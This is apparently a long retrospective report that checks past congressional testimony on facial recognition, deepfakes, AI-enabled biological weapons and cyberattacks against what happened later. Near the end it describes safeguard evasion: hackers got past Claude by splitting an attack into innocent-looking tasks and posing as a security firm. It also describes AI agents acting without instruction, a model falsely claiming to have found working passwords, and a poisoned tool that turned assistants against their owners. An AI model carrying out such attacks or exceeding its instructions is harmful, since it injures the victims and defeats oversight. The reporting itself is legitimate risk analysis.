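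Products in use can be much worse than the best ones. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software police used to search the national database of custody photos. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%.

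In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces with live facial recognition cameras and received 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. That is under 0.5% of alerts, compared with 91% in Buolamwini's example from Wales. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, but ten cases are too few to measure a disparity precisely.

Buolamwini correctly warned that wider use would probably bring more misidentifications. The known cases increased even as the error rate of good systems fell. Whittaker's broader claim in 2020 that the technology "does not work as advertised" was fair for many products but not for the best ones.

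### Was the warning about surveillance right?

Better accuracy makes surveillance more effective. Buolamwini said in 2019 that authorities could abuse facial recognition tools however accurate they were. Meadows, who was wrong about false positives, made the same argument well. He worried less about the software misidentifying his colleague Jimmy Gomez, one of the 28 members of Congress misidentified in an ACLU test, than about it identifying him correctly and the government misusing the result.

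Three days after that hearing, the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI had collected about three billion photos from the internet and was selling searches of them to police. In 2025 American immigration agents began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people they stopped in the street. In May of that year, the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although a city ordinance restricted such use.

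The forecast that surveillance would spread with little oversight held up. Whittaker's stronger claim, that facial recognition was an "existential threat to democracy and liberty", is too vague to check. Showing that harm would require evidence that people had stopped attending protests or meetings for fear of the cameras, which counts of cameras or searches can't provide.

### What became of the moratorium

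Buolamwini told the House Oversight Committee that a moratorium on police use of facial recognition was the least Congress should do, as VentureBeat reported in *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress*. ITIF called the idea misguided in its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019), arguing that a moratorium would make police less effective. In January 2020 the committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, promised a bill "in the very near future", and the senior Republican, Jim Jordan, said he wanted one too. Members of both chambers introduced a moratorium bill that June and again in later years. None passed, and by December 2026 Congress still had not enacted a general law on police use of the technology.

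Companies, cities and states went further. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology in May 2019, eight days before Buolamwini's first House hearing, so her testimony there can't have been the cause. More than a dozen cities followed. In October 2019 she supported a Massachusetts moratorium in *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538*, and the next year the state passed a weaker rule that generally requires police to get a court order. Maine adopted a stricter law in 2021. Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to serious crimes and prohibits arrests based on a match alone.

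Some bans didn't last. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval. In 2022, it allowed them to use it if the algorithm had scored at least 98% for true positives in a NIST test. But a true-positive score measures how often the software finds the right person, not how often it names the wrong one. Virginia also asked for minimal variation between groups but didn't define "minimal."

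Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has partially banned police from using live facial recognition in public places. They may use it only to find certain victims, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also forbids building face databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. Police may still search recorded footage, under looser conditions.

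One of Buolamwini's smaller requests fared better than the moratorium. She had asked for NIST to report results for combinations of sex and skin type, and seven months later it published results by sex and race together. NIST wrote that it did the work to look for effects like those in the gender-classification studies, which documents a link to her research but not to her testimony. NIST had already been publishing some demographic results since 2017.

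Whether Congress should have adopted the moratorium depends partly on what police would have lost. Parker told the House that the technology had helped identify 9,000 missing children and more than 10,000 traffickers, but he didn't say how many of them police could have found without it. A narrower rule might have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests while still allowing those searches. Detroit accepted such a rule in 2024, when it settled with Williams. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. By then Detroit officers had also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. A moratorium from the summer of 2019 until police had such a rule would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest, but not the match that led to Williams's, because Michigan State Police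 had run that search in March 2019.

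## Warnings about deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image, made or altered with AI, in which a real person seems to do or say something they never did. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019. The chairman, Adam Schiff, played a clip in which a journalist's cloned voice fooled the journalist's mother.

*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the transcript of a House Intelligence Committee hearing, records four witnesses. David Doermann, a computer scientist, had run a Pentagon programme to detect manipulated media. Jack Clark was policy director of OpenAI, and Danielle Citron was a law professor at the University of Maryland. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, studied Russian disinformation.

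### How people made deepfakes, and why detection was hard

The face-swapping software of 2019 learned to reduce pictures of two people to a shared description of pose and expression, then redraw either face from it. To make a fake, the user fed in footage of one person and had the software redraw it with the other's face. Doermann (2019) said in *Statement for the Record* that a high school student with a gaming computer could do this overnight.

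He also described generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes, a second learns to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. The second network's best estimate of the probability that an image *x* is real is *r*(*x*) ÷ (*r*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are how often *x* appears among real images and among fakes. If the fakes match the real images perfectly, *r* equals *g* and the estimate is always ½, so the second network can only guess.

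No generator was that good in 2019, but Doermann told members that investigators had only "point solutions", which looked for the traces left by particular programs. These solutions worked because deepfake developers had concentrated on fooling the eye and hadn't yet tried to hide those traces. Even ordinary video compression could destroy some of the evidence. With the right hardware he could check one suspicious video in 15 or 20 minutes, but nobody could do that for everything people uploaded.

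Most image and video generators now start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written request or a photo. A user may need only one picture of a victim to make a fake image or video, and a few seconds of speech to clone their voice.

Doermann's forecast that existing detectors would become less effective held up. The winning detector in a contest Facebook ran in 2020 was right about 65% of the time on videos unlike those it had trained on. Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on fakes that had circulated in 2024 than on older test sets. Doermann was still telling the House in 2023 that detection wasn't reliable enough to be the only solution (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript US House Hearing on Advances in Deepfake Technology*).

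### The members' fear and the experts' forecasts

Schiff, not the experts, voiced the most specific fear about the 2020 election. He wanted social media companies to act at once, "not in 2021, after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". He imagined a foreign state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe. Later he said it was hard to imagine Russia not using fake videos of police violence to divide Americans.

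In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Citron (2019) asked members to imagine a deepfake released the night before the 2020 election, showing a candidate in a tight race doing something shocking. She wrote that it "could alter the election's outcome", but she gave no probability. Her evidence about private victims was much stronger. Someone had put the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, into a sex video, which spread to phones across India alongside her home address. Ayyub couldn't work for weeks. Strangers began putting Noelle Martin's face on pornographic images when she was a student in Australia. Citron expected such videos to mainly harm women and minorities, and she told members that victims might suffer for years before the law caught up.

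She also warned that news editors might hold back genuine footage for fear that it was fake, and that wrongdoers could dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. She and the law professor Robert Chesney called the wrongdoers' advantage the "liar's dividend".

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) forecast that fakes would become easier to make and more convincing. While preparing it, Clark found so many free tools online that he didn't explore the paid ones. A former journalist, he called the threat to news organisations severe, because somebody who disliked a story could use a fake to discredit the reporter. He expected only a tiny minority of a fake's viewers to learn the truth, since corrections rarely reach as many people as the original.

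In *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, Watts (2019) expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against their opponents. In the short term he feared violence, like that caused by false WhatsApp messages in India. But he wrote that the greatest threat might come from companies, political groups and public relations firms inside the United States. The only worry he tied to a date was a fake video on election day 2020 claiming that voting systems had broken down.

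A calmer statement filed for the same hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* (Westling, 2019), began by noting that deception was nothing new.

### Elections since 2020

Schiff's fear for 2020 did not come true, as no deepfake video played a significant part in that year's presidential campaign. Fake accounts, including some in a pro-Trump network that Facebook removed in December 2019, did use AI-generated faces as profile pictures to look real, but those pictures didn't show candidates saying things they had never said.

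Facebook took a specific step in time by banning misleading AI-made videos in January 2020, but the ban probably isn't why the predicted harm didn't occur. The best detectors were poor, and a determined faker could have used another site. People who wanted to mislead voters also had an easier method, which was to edit real footage. The most notorious political fake of 2019 was a real clip of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. It drew more than 3 million views, according to the Associated Press's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019).

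By 2024 the tools for making deepfakes were far better. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary that January, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call and paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to show how dangerous AI was. A federal regulator fined him $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

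On 16 April 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on election deepfakes. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI Election Deepfakes* records warnings that China was already using AI to meddle in American politics. In his opening remarks the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the technology behind the Biden robocall "inconceivable just a few years ago", according to the U.S. Senate record. Schiff had already played members a cloned voice five years earlier. The price had since fallen, and by 2024 anyone could clone a voice free online. Colman (2024), whose company sells deepfake detection, told senators about the robocall and about Russian media falsely blaming Ukrainians for an attack on a Moscow concert hall.

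Several groups later counted the fakes of 2024:

- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined all 78 cases in a worldwide database kept by the magazine *Wired*. In half of them nobody had intended to deceive, and they judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.
- The Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no meaningful evidence that they changed a result.
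- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed in public, so they would miss most of those sent in private messages or used in phone calls. Meta also had an interest in a low figure. But all three counts agree, and the Russian operations that US agencies exposed that autumn are consistent with them. One video appeared to show a man destroying ballots in Pennsylvania, and another showed a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of voting several times in Georgia. Both resemble the attack on confidence in voting that Watts had feared for 2020, but the Russians staged them with real people on camera.

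The closest match to Citron's scenario came from Slovakia. Two days before the September 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It spread during a legal pause in campaigning, which made it harder to answer. His party lost by about five percentage points, and nobody has shown how many votes, if any, the recording changed. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's presidential election. She won days later with 63% of the vote, but because the race was not close, her victory is weak evidence of what such a fake could do in a close one.

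Watts was right that much of the material would come from domestic sources. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released an AI video of Chuck Schumer speaking words he had said only to a reporter. The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for a comparable count. Watts's forecast of violence has less support. The closest case in Britain was a fake recording from November 2023 of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, disparaging Remembrance events. Khan said it almost caused serious disorder. Riots did break out in Britain the next summer, after people spread a false name for a murderer in ordinary text rather than a deepfake.

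### Cloned voices and fraud

Fraud received little attention in 2019. Clark mentioned in a parenthesis phone scams that use synthetic voices, as an example of a problem that phone companies could reduce by making numbers harder to fake. Citron suggested that a fake video of a chief executive could wreck a company's stock market launch, because markets would react before anyone could debunk it.

One such fraud had probably already happened. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a criminal who sounded like his German boss on the phone. The firm's insurer attributed the call to voice-cloning software, though the public didn't hear of it until August. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were all deepfakes.

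Nobody has a good count of these crimes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that covers every kind of impostor. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries by the security company McAfee, 10% said an AI voice scam had targeted them. But McAfee sells protection against scams, and victims often can't tell whether a voice was a clone or a good mimic. Experiments are more informative about the risk. When Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

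Citron was right about markets, on a small scale. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices, which recovered within minutes of officials denying there had been an explosion.

### Sexual images

Members spent most of the morning on elections, but Citron's warning about private victims was the most accurate of the hearing. Three months later, the Dutch company Deeptrace reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. On the pornographic sites it studied, every victim was a woman. Deeptrace searched known sites, so it missed videos that people shared privately, but including them would be very unlikely to reverse the result.

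The problem then reached schools. Thorn, a child protection group, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a report published in 2025. About one in 17 said somebody had made a fake nude of them. The true share could be higher, because some respondents may not know about such an image or want to disclose it.

At the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, since each one represents 230. The estimate of 3 million includes people in swimwear and doesn't separate those who had consented, so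 it isn't a count of victims. Even if only one in a hundred of the sexualised images showed a real person who had not agreed to it, Grok would have produced about 30,000 such images in 11 days.

### Do deepfakes help liars?

Citron's evidence for the liar's dividend was that Donald Trump had cast doubt on two genuine recordings of himself. He did so before most people had heard of deepfakes, so the examples show that politicians will dispute genuine recordings, but not that deepfakes make such denials more convincing.

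Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), which reports five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal from a written report or a video, and some then read a statement from the politician making that false claim. The denial raised support for the politician when the evidence was text, and worked better than an apology or silence, but it mostly failed when the evidence was video.

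That is only a partial test, because Citron's claim was about a world full of realistic deepfakes, and the participants didn't yet live in one. Her claim has held up for written reports, but it is too early to say for video. Politicians are trying to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport, and a year later he told reporters that if something really bad happened he might "just blame AI".

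Citron had argued at the hearing that video is unusually persuasive because people trust their eyes and ears. Barari, Lucas and Munger presented Americans with a fabricated scandal about a senator. Nearly half believed the deepfake video, but a written or audio version was just as convincing. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British people a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. That supports Watts's warning that people who can't tell fact from fiction may end up believing nothing.

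### From testimony to reporting duties

The 2019 hearing has one clear documented link to a statute. On 16 July, Representative Stephanie Murphy proposed an amendment requiring the director of national intelligence to report on foreign deepfakes. "As the witnesses at that hearing testified," Murphy told the House, anyone with a computer, internet access and technical skills could now make a fairly convincing fake. Her wording closely follows Citron's written testimony, including the phrase "highly realistic and difficult to debunk". The House agreed to the amendment that day (Bill Sponsor, *House Amendment 578 to House Bill 3494*, 2019), and it became part of the defence act that Trump signed in December.

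The testimony supplied arguments for the amendment but not the idea. Nine months before the hearing, Murphy, Schiff and a Republican colleague had asked the intelligence director to investigate deepfakes (Vanian, 2018, *U.S. Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over the Threat of 'Deep Fakes'*). The amendment's text in the Congressional Record (2019) also takes its definition of manipulated media from another section of the bill, so the drafters were already working on the subject.

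The act requires the director to tell the intelligence committees about credible information that a foreign entity is aiming deepfakes at American elections, if the director can attribute the attempt. It also authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A note to the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* shows that Congress dropped the yearly updates to the report in 2022. Deepfake tools were becoming much better at the time.

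A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deepfakes Report Act of 2019* (2019), called for yearly reports from the Department of Homeland Security. Its sponsors introduced it 15 days after the hearing, and one of them, Will Hurd, had questioned the witnesses. Congress included a similar reporting requirement in the next defence act. The timing suggests a link to the hearing, but none is documented.

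Congress did not adopt Watts's first recommendation, which was to prohibit American officials from making or distributing manipulated content. In September 2025 Trump posted a deepfake of Schumer with a cloned voice, and in January 2026 the White House published a photo of an arrested protester altered to show her crying.

### Election laws and the courts

States moved faster than Congress. Virginia's ban on fake sexual images and Texas's ban on deceptive election videos had passed their legislatures before the June hearing, so the hearing can't have caused them. By late 2025, 28 states had laws on election deepfakes.

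At the hearing, Representative Jim Himes worried that removing fakes would threaten the long tradition of mocking politicians. His objection proved important in 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged two new California laws. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025. The judge ruled that the law restricting deceptive election content violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

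Citron had asked Congress to make that legal immunity depend on reasonable moderation. Congress hasn't done so, which left California's second law open to challenge. Kohls also sued over Minnesota's law. In that case, the state's expert on deepfakes, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, filed a declaration citing papers that didn't exist. He had used ChatGPT to help write it, and the judge excluded the declaration.

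### The Take It Down Act and labels

During the 2019 hearing, Representative Denny Heck asked whether what happened to Ayyub would be a crime in the United States. Citron answered that the person who started it probably couldn't be prosecuted. That changed on 19 May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the law makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images without consent.

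The act also gives victims a way to get images removed. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests, and they must take down an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026). The rule covers most sites and apps that host users' content, and companies that break it face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools make people in photos appear nude.

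The removal rule resembles Citron's advice that platforms should act on deepfakes once someone reports them, since they can't filter them out in advance. No documented link connects the rule to her testimony. The sponsor, Ted Cruz, credited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, where Citron was vice president when she testified, welcomed the criminal ban but opposed the removal rule, arguing that people could easily misuse it against lawful images. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

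Clark and Watts both recommended labels, and Clark also wanted editing software to log changes to an image. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring labels. Under its AI Act, generators must mark their output in a form that software can read from 2 August 2026, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them from the same date, with lighter duties for art and satire. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks. There is no documented link between these rules and the American testimony.

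Labels help only if platforms show them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video carrying such a label to eight social media services, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

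## Warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks

At the Senate Judiciary hearing of 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned that AI might soon enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. He gave a timeframe of two to three years, attached a condition and described the tests behind the warning. His warning is therefore easier to check than most testimony about catastrophes, although the condition complicates this.

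### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could contribute to the misuse of biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply every missing step, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

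That is a forecast about the information AI will be able to provide. He added that it could greatly widen the range of people technically able to mount a large attack. The first forecast could come true without the second, because someone with perfect instructions may still lack the skill to follow them.

Amodei left the condition out of the opening statement he read aloud. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he restored it near the end of the hearing. He told Senator Josh Hawley that he would target 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and that without restraints on AI "we're going to have a really bad time". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had opened the hearing by saying that some witnesses expected the worst biological dangers in two years, or perhaps sooner. He did not mention the condition or the third year.

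Four months earlier, Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, had told another Senate committee that AI might help people design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature", and had asked for more spending on biodefence (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). He was worried about new weapons, while Amodei was worried about existing know-how reaching more people. Help with design would matter most to a state that already employs skilled scientists.

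Matheny gave no date, so his forecast is too vague to check. One early sign that AI can design viruses came in September 2025, when researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that 16 of roughly 300 AI-written designs had produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the work doesn't show that AI could design something worse than the most dangerous natural human diseases.

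### The first tests and the doubts about them

Anthropic asked Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, to test its models. Casagrande (2023) described the work in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, for one of Chuck Schumer's private forums that December. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need and asked each one at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least occasionally.

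To find out how fast the models were improving, Gryphon tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help might exist a year later. This supports Amodei's extrapolation, but a one-year trend is short for projecting two or three years ahead.

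Casagrande also admitted that nobody had run a large enough experiment to show whether AI would help an attacker more than a search engine or a library. Researchers call this extra help "uplift", and measuring it requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't.

The early comparisons gave sceptics good reason to doubt the warning. Casagrande described a preliminary RAND exercise in which teams planned an attack on paper. Teams with AI did significantly better than teams with only the internet on the operational side, but not on the scientific side. RAND's full report, in January 2024, found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Some of the first reassuring evidence thus came from Matheny's own organisation. The same month, OpenAI reported a test with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists'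 accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They called much of it speculative and concluded that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who had said much the same about the models of 2023 and whose forecast was about those of 2025 and 2026.

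### Novices at a screen

By 2025 the models could provide far more knowledge. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on difficult problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably overstates the novices' advantage.

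The models often did better alone than when novices directed them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well. Practice could close that gap even if the models don't improve.

### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The graders didn't know which group each sample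 came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Finished the three core tasks: actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes, the trial could not rule out an important difference. With so few, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it. However, the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

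The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes in exact genetic analysis that a beginner may not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

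Casagrande expected the models of 2024 to make far fewer of the errors that ruin long scientific projects, unless someone prevented that improvement. This forecast was wrong, because the models of mid-2025 still made enough of these errors to mislead beginners.

The trial could overstate or understate the real danger. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would struggle to obtain. But they were beginners, and people who already know some biology can ask better questions and spot more mistakes. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody has published a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory.

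Other researchers think the laboratory results are too reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scholarly review, describes a later analysis which argues that people overstate the importance of hands-on skill and that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through making a known dangerous virus. Amodei forecast such guidance, but only another laboratory trial can show how many people could follow it.

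### Scoring a warning that has a condition

In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Classifiers checked conversations for help with biological and similar weapons, and the company tightened the model's protection against theft. Zhang and colleagues noted that Anthropic's own trials, in which access to AI notably improved people's plans, contributed to the decision. Anthropic said it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July.

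These decisions show that two developers found the forecast plausible as its date approached. They don't confirm the forecast, since both companies acted out of uncertainty and Amodei runs one of them.

By December 2026 there was no publicly known biological attack in which AI had played an important part. Amodei was right if the safeguards stopped one and wrong if AI could never have given an attacker enough help, but the public record of attacks would look the same in either case.

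The absence of attacks would be weak evidence even without safeguards, because large biological attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year and AI doubles it. The chance of three years without an attack then falls from 97% (0.99³) to 94% (0.98³). Three years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the risk had doubled. Even if AI made an attack ten times as likely, the chance of three years without one would be 73%.

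It is also unclear whether anyone met Amodei's condition. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the participants who had AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Amodei had warned senators that attackers might steal a model or adapt one that its developer had released for anyone to download. A company that runs its own model can cut off a suspicious user, but it loses that power once people have their own copies. Matheny similarly told senators in April 2023 that the most likely danger came from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

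Users can remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and no known attack has come from those models either. This weakens any claim that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards prevented an attack, though the best downloadable models have usually been some months behind those companies' best models.

Some developers judge a new model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of its Beam model helped a novice with planning more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection was only starting laboratory trials. Even with large trials, if each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

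Hong and colleagues tested the conditional warning in the best way, by removing the safeguards in a controlled setting. Their trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, spanning the second anniversary of Amodei's testimony. Even without classifiers, AI had not by then made beginners capable of the whole process. The period Amodei gave ended in July 2026, and nobody has published a similar trial of that year's much stronger models.

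His forecast about knowledge has mostly held up, because by 2025 models could match specialists on many questions that once required their expertise. Outsiders can't confirm that AI can now supply every missing step, because nobody responsible would publish a list of those steps. His forecast about people fits best under "too early to say", even though its date has passed, because nobody has done the experiment that could settle it.

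### Two early views of cyberattacks

Early testimony on cyberattacks was more hopeful. In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, Moore (2016) predicted that AI tools would provide "a new and more definitive defense" against hackers. He didn't say when this would happen or how to measure it.

At a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing in June 2018, Representative Marc Veasey asked Greg Brockman of OpenAI about a report on malicious uses of AI to which OpenAI had contributed. Brockman said it covered what people might do in the future. He worried about hackers taking over AI systems that act on people's behalf, such as a fleet of autonomous vehicles. He wanted people to think about such attacks before they became a problem, because companies were going to deploy these systems on a large scale.

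Brockman's answer concentrated on attacks *against* AI systems. The report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage and colleagues, also forecast that attackers would use AI to reduce the labor of attacks such as writing a convincing fake email for each victim. This forecast proved more important, but a member who heard only Brockman's answer would have missed it.

His own warning came true in a less dramatic form than hijacked cars. In August 2025 attackers tampered with Nx, a popular tool for programmers, so that it used the AI assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and other secrets. The assistants' ability to read files and act on instructions made them useful to the attackers as well as to their owners.

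### Did AI give defenders the advantage?

Moore's hope had some support by 2025. That August the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 61%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

A repair rate of 61% is impressive but far from a definitive defence. If a program has five serious flaws and a defender has a 61% chance of fixing each one, the chance of fixing all five is 0.61⁵, or about 8%, and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Even at a repair rate of 95%, the chance of fixing all five would be 77%.

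Attackers can also use the same tools to find flaws. Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing* reports that a hearing on 4 June 2026 covered how AI was helping defenders find flaws, decide which were urgent and repair them, and how it was helping adversaries find and exploit flaws on a larger scale. Defenders have one advantage, because a software company can run the tools before it releases a product, but they lose it when customers are slow to install repairs. Moore's forecast is too vague to check, but AI has clearly helped attackers as well as defenders.

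### When AI carried out most of the attack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Logan Graham of Anthropic described the campaign to a House subcommittee on 17 December. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, called it the first confirmed case in which AI agents carried out most of a cyberattack on their own. A person chose the targets and gave general directions, and Claude then investigated several targets at once and searched for weaknesses. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents acted without instruction.

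Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The hackers had got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. These tactics are hard to block without also refusing real security firms, which give AI many of the same instructions.

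In his 2023 testimony, Amodei listed cybersecurity among the fields where he feared large-scale misuse, though he was especially concerned about biology. The first well-documented case of AI doing most of an attacker's work, just over two years later, was a cyberattack. One likely reason a cyberattack came first is that an AI agent can carry one out itself from a computer and learn within seconds whether each step has worked. A biological attack would still require a person with a laboratory, where mistakes can take days to discover.

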